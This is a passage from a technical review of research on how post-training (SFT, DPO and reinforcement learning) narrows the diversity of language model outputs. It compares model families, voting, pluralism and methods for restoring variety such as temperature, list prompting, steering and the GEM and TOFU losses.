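| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

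The largest disagreement is over MBPP. The published 38% equals 100% minus 62%, so it may be the share that came from removing mistakes. In a separate measurement, Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the programs by breaking their code into small fragments of syntax. The average distance between two correct programs was 0.93 for the base model and 0.69 for Instruct, which also suggests that correct MBPP programs became much less varied.

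The low share for HumanEval is uncertain because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. $D_c$ includes only problems with at least two correct answers, so the base model's score for correct answers is based on at most 23 problems, while Instruct's is based on nearly all 164.

This could affect the other tasks too. The problems that a base model solves at least twice are probably the easier ones, and correct solutions to easy problems may be more alike. The base model's correct answers would then look less varied than they would on the full set, which would understate how much training reduced that variety. The comparison would be fairer if it used only the problems that both models solved at least twice.

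Even with these problems, the results show that training does not reduce variety only by removing mistakes. On five of the six tasks, more than half of Instruct's loss of variety remained among correct answers. Whether this loss is harmful depends on what the answers are for. Someone who only wants the result of a mathematics problem is not harmed if the correct answers become more alike.

### When voting stops helping

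One use for varied answers is majority voting, in which a program samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. On GSM8K, voting over 16 solutions raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain to the lack of variety in Think's answers.

Think also had much less room to improve, so comparing equally accurate models is more informative. On algebra problems, Think without its written reasoning and the mathematics version of RL-Zero both solved about 49% on the first attempt. RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

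The benefit of voting, however, probably depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer, rather than on variety among its correct solutions. Two correct solutions count as two votes for the same answer whether or not they use the same method. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time and scatters its mistakes over many different answers. Voting would make it right nearly every time. Suppose another model is always right on half of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. Voting wouldn't help it at all, even though both models have an accuracy of 50%. The correct solutions of a model like RL-Zero may be varied for the same reason that its mistakes are scattered, which would explain why the two go together.

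Voting can also make a model less accurate. On TruthfulQA, it lowered Think's score from 8.6% to 6.9% and the base model's from 10.0% to 8.6%, but barely changed Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues say that a loss of variety amplifies the error when the most common answer is a misconception. These scores are weak evidence for that, because the misconceptions were already the most common answers before fine-tuning.

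### Several views in one answer

For questions without a single correct answer, much of the variety may not be lost. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that a tuned model combines in one answer what its base model would spread over several. For example, a base model asked a contested question five times may answer yes three times and no twice, while a tuned model may give the arguments for both sides every time. The tuned model's answers are more alike, but a person who reads only one answer learns more from the tuned model.

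The tests mainly compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF. On contested questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412. The overlap in vocabulary between answers to the same question was also higher for the chat model, at 0.36 compared with 0.17. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model gave both sides much more often. The chat model also took the same position more consistently when asked again.

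Lake and colleagues then looked for useful information in the base model's answers that was missing from the chat model's. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content also appeared in the chat model's answer. The base answers with the most missing content tended to be unhelpful, and most of the content in the helpful ones also appeared in the chat model's answers.

This is good evidence that output diversity can fall without narrowing the range of views a user sees. However, a 412-word answer can easily cover the content of a 37-word one, and GPT-4 might underrate answers that don't resemble its own. The argument also applies only when one reply can usefully combine several answers, as it can with opinions about a tax but not with short stories.

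The Olmo 3 results on contested topics may have another explanation. Instruct's answers to the same question contradicted each other less after training, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a narrowing of views. This could happen because the answers all take the same side or because they all give both sides. Sorting Olmo 3's answers by position, as Lake and colleagues did for Llama 2, would show which is happening.

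I don't think the analysis of correct answers by Karouzos and colleagues settles their disagreement with Lake and colleagues. Karouzos and colleagues say it does, because both explanations are right to a degree that varies by task. But all six of their tasks have answers that a program can check, whereas Lake and colleagues chose questions with several reasonable answers. The shares for mathematics and code therefore don't measure how many useful opinions a model has lost.

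### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, raise a different objection, that variety has little practical value if the answers are bad. By ordinary measures, preference-tuned models were often less varied, especially those trained with reinforcement learning. But when the researchers counted only outputs that met a quality threshold, preference-tuned models were more varied than SFT and base models.

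Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model writes ten different programs in ten attempts, and three of them work. A tuned model writes six different programs in ten attempts, and five of them work. The base model's programs are more varied, but the tuned model gives its user more working programs to choose from.

Karouzos and colleagues' measure doesn't reflect how many correct answers a model produces, because it is an average distance between them. On HumanEval, 16 attempts by the base model produced an average of 0.3 working programs, compared with 13 for Instruct. The average distance between two working programs was smaller for Instruct, but someone who wanted several working programs would still do better with it.

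However, a model that gives more good answers doesn't always give a wider variety of them. On GSM8K, the base model gave about 8 correct solutions in 16 attempts, equivalent to 1.7 effectively different solutions by the Vendi score. Think gave about 15 correct solutions, equivalent to only 1.3. On this task, counting only correct solutions doesn't reverse the loss of diversity.

The right amount of variety also depends on the task, as the title of Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues' *LLM Output Homogenization Is Task Dependent* (2025) suggests. Karouzos and colleagues cite it to support the claim that current methods can't selectively preserve variety where it's useful. A model should give the same answer every time it's asked for the capital of France, but one that keeps suggesting "Elara" isn't much help to someone who wants names for a character, even if the name is good.

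The conflict is clearest in short stories. A language model acting as judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, although the tuned models' stories were much less varied. A tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants one story. For someone who wants sixteen to choose from, the better choice depends on how many of the base model's stories are worth reading, and Karouzos and colleagues didn't filter the stories by quality before measuring their variety.

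## Do all model families change in the same way?

Much of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from Tülu and Olmo models, all tuned by one developer, the Allen Institute for AI. To show that SFT and DPO narrow text in general, researchers need to compare base models with tuned versions of the same models across several families. If variety falls in every comparison, the direction of the effect is systematic. Its size may still differ, and a drop of 10% in one family and 80% in another would mean that the recipe or the base model matters a lot.

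Comparisons between finished models are more common, but they don't show whether tuning changed each family in the same way. If assistants from five developers all name an oak when asked for a tree, tuning may have made them alike, or their base models may already have tended to name oaks.

### Branching factors before and after tuning

Yang and colleagues tested the widest set of matched base and tuned models. They measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on stories, news articles, exam questions, a task with banned words and continuations of random strings. They also tested pairs from the OLMo 2 and Qwen families.

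The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times as high as the tuned models'. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. Among the Llama models, tuning affected the branching factor far more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. OLMo 2 showed the smallest reduction overall. Because model families divide text into tokens differently, the direction of these changes is easier to compare than their exact size.

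The size of the difference also depends on the sampling settings. Yang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for these comparisons. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the tuned version. Even this small difference compounds with length, so that over 200 tokens a branching factor of 1.31 gives about 100 times as many effective answers as one of 1.28.

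The branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more of its own text. This suggests that some narrowing within an answer comes from the model building on what it has already written. Tuning lowers the starting branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

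Yang and colleagues also measured the change at each stage, using stories, and found that both SFT and DPO lowered the branching factor in every case. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In another publicly released series of models, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with SFT and to 2.17 with DPO. All of these figures come from only 11 story plots, so the difference between the two OLMo models could partly be due to chance.

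### Simulated people

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked at a different kind of variety, namely whether a model can stand in for a population of people who think differently. They simulated 150 people by changing the prompt or the temperature, and asked each one twice which colour went with each of 199 words. For each word, they compared how much one person's two answers differed ($\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$) with how much different people's answers differed ($\Delta E_{\text{population}}$):

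$$d = \text{average over people of } \frac{\lvert \Delta E_{\text{internal}} - \Delta E_{\text{population}} \rvert}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The score is meant to be low if all the simulated people draw their colours from the same distribution, however varied that distribution is. However, each person gives only two answers, so chance differences also raise the score. Real people scored 15.82, and no model scored nearly as high. Preference-tuned models scored 0.495 lower on average than the models they were paired with.

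A second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probability by 0.079 on average. Gemma was a partial exception in both tests because its preference-tuned version wasn't consistently less varied when the temperature was changed.

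The five pairs of models came from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, but we can learn little about SFT from them. In four of the pairs, both models are tuned. The fifth consists of the Llama 2 base model and its chat version, but Murthy and colleagues left the base model out of both tests because too many of its replies were invalid.

The pairs don't cleanly isolate the effect of preference tuning either. Hugging Face made the preference-tuned versions of Mistral and Gemma, called Zephyr, by applying its own SFT and DPO to the base models. The versions they were compared with came from Mistral and Google, so any difference could come from the SFT data. The clearest before-and-after test of DPO, on the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2, appears only in the results for animals and politicians.

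### One word at a time

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tests each training stage more strictly. It uses 96 requests with one-word answers, such as "Name a tree", so answer length and layout can't distort the scores. Parikh sampled 20 answers to each request from every stage of three open models. The table converts the reported entropies to effective numbers of answers, which can't exceed 20 here.

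| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

SFT at least halved the effective number in all three. The real loss is likely to be smaller, because the base models had to complete plain text and some of their variety probably came from failing to answer the question. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has no released versions from the middle of post-training, the number fell from 10.6 in the base model to 4.1 in the final one.

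DPO had a less consistent effect. It cut the effective number by 23% in OLMo 3 7B but by only 3% in Tülu, and Tülu's answers matched the most common answer among other companies' models slightly less often after DPO. Tülu 3 8B is closely related to the model in which Li and colleagues saw effective rank rise during both SFT and DPO, yet the variety of Tülu's one-word answers halved during SFT and barely changed during DPO.

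### How much is there before tuning?

If base models already lean towards the same answers, tuning may mostly bring out a tendency that pretraining created. Yang and colleagues tested this idea by having the Llama 3 70B base model write answers, with the much smaller tuned Llama 3 8B writing one word instead whenever the base model's most probable token had a low probability. The tuned model stepped in mostly near the beginning, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. The base model could therefore write predictable text once it had the right start. However, the tuned model wrote words at points where no token had a high probability, so it also made some of the choices that would have made answers differ.

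Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used a simpler method. They asked three base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and got varied answers from Llama, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the answers became much more alike. The table gives each model's favourite comparison with that opening, and how often the model used it:

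| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three families therefore have strong favourites before any fine-tuning, but they share only some of them. (The lighthouse, so common in tuned models' stories, was already Qwen3's favourite here.)

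A base model that continues "Sure! Happy to help." with a stock metaphor may be imitating earlier tuned models as well as drawing on what it learned from ordinary writing. Recent pretraining data includes text from the web, where people have been posting chatbots' answers since 2022, and this opening line strongly hints that a chatbot is speaking. Running the same test on Pythia, whose pretraining text is older than these chatbots, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

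Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on other topics. They then added one metaphor for each of their five topics. When the added metaphor used the comparison that the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's metaphors on the topic. Adding a single metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model still compared time to a river 48% of the time. They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one.

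That conclusion is too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich once the data contained five to seven copies of it. Real tuning sets have millions of examples, and many of them may repeat the same habits.

Parikh's results help to explain how a base model can favour one answer and still give varied ones. Out of about six popular answers to each request, the base models gave the highest probability to the most popular one in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT left this share at 68%. But a model can keep the same most likely answer and still lose most of its variety. For example, a base model might name an oak 40% of the time and three other trees 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If tuning changes these probabilities to 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%, oak is still the most likely answer, but the effective number of trees falls from 3.6 to 1.3.

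Pretraining may also remove some variety by itself. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took short openings from the training text of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and compared the real continuations with the models' own. Each opening in the text has only one real continuation, so they couldn't measure variety one opening at a time. They scored all the openings and continuations together, then divided out the variety of the openings:

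$$\text{conditional Vendi score} = \frac{\text{Vendi score of openings paired with their continuations}}{\text{Vendi score of openings alone}}$$

When Wu and Farnia sampled directly from the models' probabilities, the diversity score was 12% lower than the training text's for OLMo, and 8% lower for Pythia and GPT-Neo. Choosing only from the more probable tokens widened the gap. Pythia and GPT-Neo have had no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have caused their lower scores. But the continuations were only two to four tokens long, too short to show whether a base model's stories are less varied than the stories it learned from. The 8% to 12% also isn't comparable with the drops in diversity that other researchers measured after SFT.

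### How alike are the finished models?

Finished models resemble one another most clearly in short answers. Parikh sent each of the 96 requests eight times to 105 models from more than twenty developers. In 28 of the categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all replies. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, and when asked for a tool, they answered "hammer" 95% of the time. Of the replies to "Pick a word", 46% were "serendipity".

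Word frequency doesn't fully explain this. In 82 of the 96 categories, the models' most popular answer was not the one that appears most often in ordinary text. "Serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

People also have favourite answers, so the models' replies should be compared with theirs. For 20 of the categories, Parikh used a survey from around 2004 that recorded the first answer American students gave. The most popular answer in a category made up 69% of the models' replies on average, compared with 36% of the students'. This comparison is slightly unfair because each model answered eight times and each student only once. But when Parikh gave each model one vote in 14 of the categories, the models still produced only 2.2 effective answers, compared with 8.9 for the students.

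Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, made a similar comparison with plots. They took 44 prompts and human stories from Reddit and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. For each story, they used a judging method to pick which of two others had the more similar plot. When one of the two came from the same model as the first story, it was picked more than 80% of the time for almost all the large models. When the first story and one of the two were by people, the human story was picked only 30.8% of the time.

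A rate below 50% means that a person's story was usually more similar to a model's story than to another person's. This can happen if models write something close to an average story, because an average can be nearer to each person's story than people's stories are to each other. People checked 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the method on 82%.

In this test, a version of OLMo 3 7B from just after SFT was the least repetitive model, at 62.6%. Thennal and Hatzel left out its base model because it couldn't write coherent stories. The SFT version's figure is low partly because the pool also included the DPO and reinforcement learning versions of the same model, whose stories were often good matches for its own.

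Jiang and colleagues studied longer answers to everyday requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that answers with different ideas often exceed 0.8 too, but pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' study did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the first study's answers about time from 43 open models. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and the weaver in only 3.3%, although the first study had described the weaver as the centre of a second group. In their own set of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaver appeared in 13.6% of answers, so the models agree much less on a second image than they do on the river.

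### Do larger models vary less?

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, asked 20 finished models for ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts and counted how many were really different. Within a family, larger models often gave fewer different answers:

| Family | Model size and average number of different answers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 5.66; 9B: 3.25; 27B: 3.03 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 6.74; 3B: 5.10; 8B: 5.24; 70B: 2.49; 405B: 3.20 |

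There are exceptions even here. The largest Llama model gave more distinct answers than the 70-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o gave more than GPT-4o mini (2.88 and 2.65). The Llama models come from three releases, so they differ in training as well as size.

Some of the small models' variety was of little use. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a score that counts only new answers and weights them by quality. The smallest Llama model scored 2.81 and the 8-billion-parameter one 3.76, although the smallest gave a larger number of distinct answers. But among the Gemma 2 models, the smallest still scored highest.

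All 20 models had already been tuned. Larger models might lose more variety during tuning, or their base models might have less to begin with. Measuring the Gemma 2 base models at all three sizes would show which is happening.

### Different habits in a million poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) found more differences between families. They collected 1.1 million poems from 16 tuned models in the Qwen, Llama, Ministral, Gemma, OLMo and GPT-OSS families. The poems covered 15 forms, such as haiku and sonnets, and 248 topics. Each model received 19 differently worded requests for each combination of form and topic.

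Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but most other frequent words and phrases were common in only one model family. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Gemma models and in no more than 2% of those by any other model. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

The amount of repetition also varied. Matthews and Hamilton compared pairs of poems with the same form and topic, and divided the number of content words that both poems used by the number that either used. The average was 0.097 for OLMo 3 7B and 0.148 for Qwen3 4B and 8B. These were the two smallest Qwen3 models they tested, and the larger ones repeated themselves less, which is the opposite of the usual pattern on NoveltyBench. But each model used its own default sampling settings, which could explain some of the difference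 between families.

The models also used many words only rarely. Each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all the pairs in its poems, depending on the model. In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the most common 1% made up 12%. Part of this gap comes from the size of the collections. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers more of the total.

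Matthews and Hamilton argue that their results complicate the idea that all families are converging on one form of collapse. The poems support this for vocabulary, but the families could still be expressing the same ideas in different words, the pattern Qiu and colleagues found in ordinary answers. The set includes no base models, so we can't tell from the poems what tuning changed. Gemma's "plea" could come from its pretraining text, its example answers or its preference data.

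### Why agreement between families can mislead

If five developers tuned their models on answers from the same teacher model, all five models would move towards that teacher's habits. Finding that tuning narrowed all five would then be closer to one experiment repeated on five base models than to five independent confirmations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different developers' models may be so alike because they were trained on shared data or on text written by other models. They couldn't test this, because most of the developers keep their training data secret.

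This problem affects some of the best evidence. The stage-by-stage results of Parikh and of Fortier and colleagues rely on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and the same developer designed the post-training of both model families.

In Klypa and Cherednichenko's experiment, five of six models had almost the same overlap in wording on short prompts after tuning on the same dataset, Alpaca, even though one of the five, Qwen3, had started with far more overlap than the rest. The final overlap seems to have depended mostly on the tuning data, so the amount each model changed depended on its starting overlap.

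A base model's text can have less variety before tuning because the model has already seen instructions and answers during pretraining. Fortier and colleagues suspect this of Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other base models to produce stock metaphors. If they are right, tuning would appear to remove less variety from Qwen3 than from Llama, even if the two finished models were equally repetitive, because Qwen3 would have lost some of its variety during what its developer calls pretraining.

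Models with almost the same origin can also differ greatly in how varied their answers are. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but Parikh found that V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 in only 7. V3.2 had some continued training as well as a new reinforcement learning recipe, so post-training may not explain the whole difference. The two models' scores were closer at a temperature of 0, which suggests that V3.2 mainly spreads its probability over more answers. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat one release as typical of its family.

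Successive releases from one developer don't all change in the same direction, either. Parikh's scores show later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models giving more conventional answers, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models became less conventional. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no clear trend across the six main developers.

Outsiders can't measure how tuning changes GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies haven't released the base versions. The evidence on tuning's effects therefore comes from open models, which may have different training data and go through fewer rounds of post-training.

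A better test would use four base models from different developers and two sets of tuning data, one with answers from a single teacher and one with answers written by many people. Researchers would apply the same SFT and DPO to all eight combinations and sample answers after each step. If the results grouped by tuning data, most of the apparent differences between families would come from their tuning recipes. If they grouped by base model, pretraining would have a larger role than most current comparisons can show. Including Pythia among the four would also give a starting point that no chatbot's answers had influenced.

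## Can the variety be kept or brought back?

Different sampling or prompting could bring back the missing answers if training only made them unlikely. If a model can no longer write them at all, developers have to change the training itself.

Training never lowers an answer's probability to exactly zero, but with a very weak KL penalty it can fall to about one in $10^{43}$. For a one-token answer, doubling the temperature increases that probability to roughly its square root, which is still less than one in $10^{21}$.

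Some earlier results suggest that much of the variety is easier to recover. Removing the chat template made several tuned models' answers more varied, and skipping the written reasoning did the same for some of Olmo 3's summaries.

### Can a model still give the other answer when asked?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to always choose one side. They used SFT for all three models, as well as DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF for Llama.

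With SFT, the models came to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They also gradually stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. The same happened with DPO and RLHF, and more so when the pull towards the reference model was weak. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in free text, but this ability also declined with further training.

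A model might fail here because it rejects the instruction or because it cannot identify which action fits the requested value. Dierking and colleagues asked the models which action expressed which value, and accuracy on this recognition task fell at about the same rate as the ability to follow the instruction. They then briefly trained the Llama versions that scored near zero on both, using only recognition questions. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default.

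Such a quick recovery suggests that the ability was hidden rather than gone. It isn't proof, because telling an individualist action from a collectivist one may be easy to relearn, and the recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary post-training mixes many values. Still, the experiment can distinguish a model that changes its answer on request from one that doesn't, which a diversity score can't do if both otherwise recommend the same action every time.

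### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature requires no training, although consumer chat apps usually don't offer the setting. It works best on short answers, because every extra token is another chance to draw something nonsensical. Suppose that at each step one sensible token has nearly all the probability, while 10,000 nonsensical ones have one chance in 100 million each. For an answer of 200 tokens:

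| Temperature | Chance of nonsense at each step | Chance of nonsense somewhere in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 1.4 | 1.9% | 98% |

A top-p cut-off would exclude these tokens, but it also excludes unusual tokens that make sense.

Real models show a similar decline. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The stories varied more at temperature 1.4, but one example broke down into invented words and fragments of code. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem, because quality dropped sharply. Yun and colleagues found that answers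 remained too similar even at high temperatures.

### Asking for several answers at once

A model that always tells the same joke can't fill a list of five with it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of lost variety, based a method called Verbalized Sampling on this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example: the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and software then picks one joke at random according to those probabilities. (The probabilities are part of the text the model writes. They needn't match how often it would tell each joke if asked for only one.)

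Most of the benefit may come from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions that have many valid ones. The table gives the percentage of valid answers covered when a model could list up to 100:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request in the user's message | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| The same, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
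| Plain request in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Asking the models for probabilities helped when the request was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a chat). But for both models, the plain request in the user's message did better than the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

Lists also have limits that this test doesn't measure. They vary the answers within one reply, so two people who each ask for five jokes might get the same five. Sixteen full-length stories would make a very long reply. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuned models' stories were more varied when the models wrote several in one context, but still less varied than the base models' stories.

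### Adjusting a finished model

Steering methods change what happens inside a trained model without training it again. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, look for weights that matter more for creative prompts than for ordinary ones. They run both kinds through the model, including pairs as short as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and score each weight by

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lvert W_{ij} \rvert \, \lVert x_j \rVert$$

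where $x_j$ is the input that the weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies. A weight scores highly if it is large and usually receives large inputs. They take the highest-scoring weights for the creative prompts, drop any that also score highly for the ordinary prompts, and multiply the rest by $1+\alpha$.

Schapiro and colleagues tried this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On a test that asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible, the adjusted models scored at the 94th percentile of human results on average, compared with the 88th for prompting alone. The researchers then had 720 people rate the models' unusual uses for everyday objects and their ideas for game-show challenges. Originality rose by 0.36 standard deviations for the uses and 0.40 for the challenges, but people found the uses less practical.

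Activation steering did just as well on the word test. It adds a fixed vector to the hidden states as the model writes. This is a deliberate version of the constant shift that can change a model's text without changing its effective rank, although steering applies the shift partway through the model. The vector came from comparing good and bad answers to the word test, and its benefits didn't reliably carry over to the other two tasks.

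The word test doesn't measure output diversity, because a model could get a perfect score by giving the same ten unrelated words every time. Schapiro and colleagues report that mode collapse also decreased on all three tasks. However, they chose each model's settings by its results on the word test, which probably inflates those results. They also found evidence that the weights for divergent thinking can't be separated from those for factual reasoning, so a stronger adjustment could make a model less accurate.

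### Changing the fine-tuning loss

Li, Chen and colleagues, who worked out how ordinary SFT drains the likeliest alternatives, proposed a replacement loss called GEM. For an example token $y$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = -\log p(y) + \sum_v p^{\beta}(v) \log p(v)$$

Here $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token, and $p^{\beta}$ is the same distribution at a temperature $\beta$ below 1, which makes it more concentrated. Training treats $p^{\beta}$ as fixed. The first term is the usual SFT loss, and the second penalises the model for giving more probability to tokens that are already likely.

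Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM changes the weights exactly as the loss $-\beta \log p^{\beta}(y)$ does, which is ordinary cross-entropy at the lower temperature $\beta$. This explains why GEM is gentler than ordinary SFT. Suppose SFT has raised the probability of "a hamster" to 87%, with "a cat" at 8% and "a goldfish" at 5%. Ordinary SFT pushes up the score of "a hamster" with a strength of one minus its probability, or 0.13. If $\beta$ is 0.7, GEM uses the sharpened probability of 95%, so its push is only 0.05.

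When each prompt has several example answers, GEM makes the model's answers more varied than the examples. If the examples are 90% hamsters, 5% cats and 5% goldfish, a model that fits GEM's objective perfectly produces 79% hamsters, 10.5% cats and 10.5% goldfish at the normal sampling temperature. This raises the effective number of answers from 1.48 in the data to 1.93. With only one example answer per prompt, GEM and ordinary SFT have the same optimum, so GEM preserves variety only because training stops before reaching it.

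Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, also gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOFU}} = -g(p)\,\beta \log p^{\beta}(y), \qquad g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p (1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

In $g$, $p$ is the model's probability for the example token. If $\gamma$ is 2, a token with a probability of 10% gets about 42 times the weight of one with 90%. Rare patterns in the data therefore have more influence, and common ones the model has already learned have less.

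The table gives the average Self-BLEU overlap (lower means more varied) and quality rating out of 5 for their six models after tuning on Alpaca.

| Training | Stories: overlap | Quality | Short prompts: overlap | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

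TOFU removed most of the extra overlap that SFT had caused, but lowered quality by about 0.2 points. The last row shows another loss designed to increase variety. Models trained with it gave answers with by far the least overlap, but those answers were worse than the untuned models', so overlap alone is not enough to judge these methods.

Klypa and Cherednichenko write that average success rates with TOFU stayed the same or fell slightly, but the drop was larger in some of the mathematics tests. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B on GSM8K, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 60% with ordinary SFT to 47% with TOFU, while the share of problems solved at least once rose from 82% to 88%. On this test, TOFU is therefore better for someone who can check many attempts but worse for someone who will read only the first.

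Because GEM and TOFU both have a temperature built in, the most informative comparison would be with an ordinary SFT model sampled at a higher temperature. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that GEM produces different weights, not just flatter probabilities, because training is too short to reach the optimum. These scores don't measure whether that difference is useful.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) criticises GEM and similar methods for treating every token alike. *SED-SFT* instead tries to preserve alternatives only where the model has a real choice. It adds up the probabilities of the model's top few tokens and skips positions where the total is very high, as it often is for fixed conjunctions and formatting. This should protect accuracy, but the total can also be high because the model overuses one option. If a model gives "Elara" 95% of the probability when naming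 a character, this test would treat the name much as it treats a factual answer, such as the capital of France, and wouldn't try to preserve other names.

People also want different amounts of variety for different tasks. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the set of contested prompts of the same name, trains a model to produce varied answers on demand. In mathematics and code, a model trained this way produced more varied attempts during later reinforcement learning than one that started from ordinary SFT.

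### Choosing a topic before writing

Springer and colleagues, in their work on annotations, go further and change pretraining as well. They split the choice of an answer into two steps: deciding what it will be about, and writing it. If $z$ is a short description of the content, the distribution they want is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q^{*}(y \mid x, z)$$

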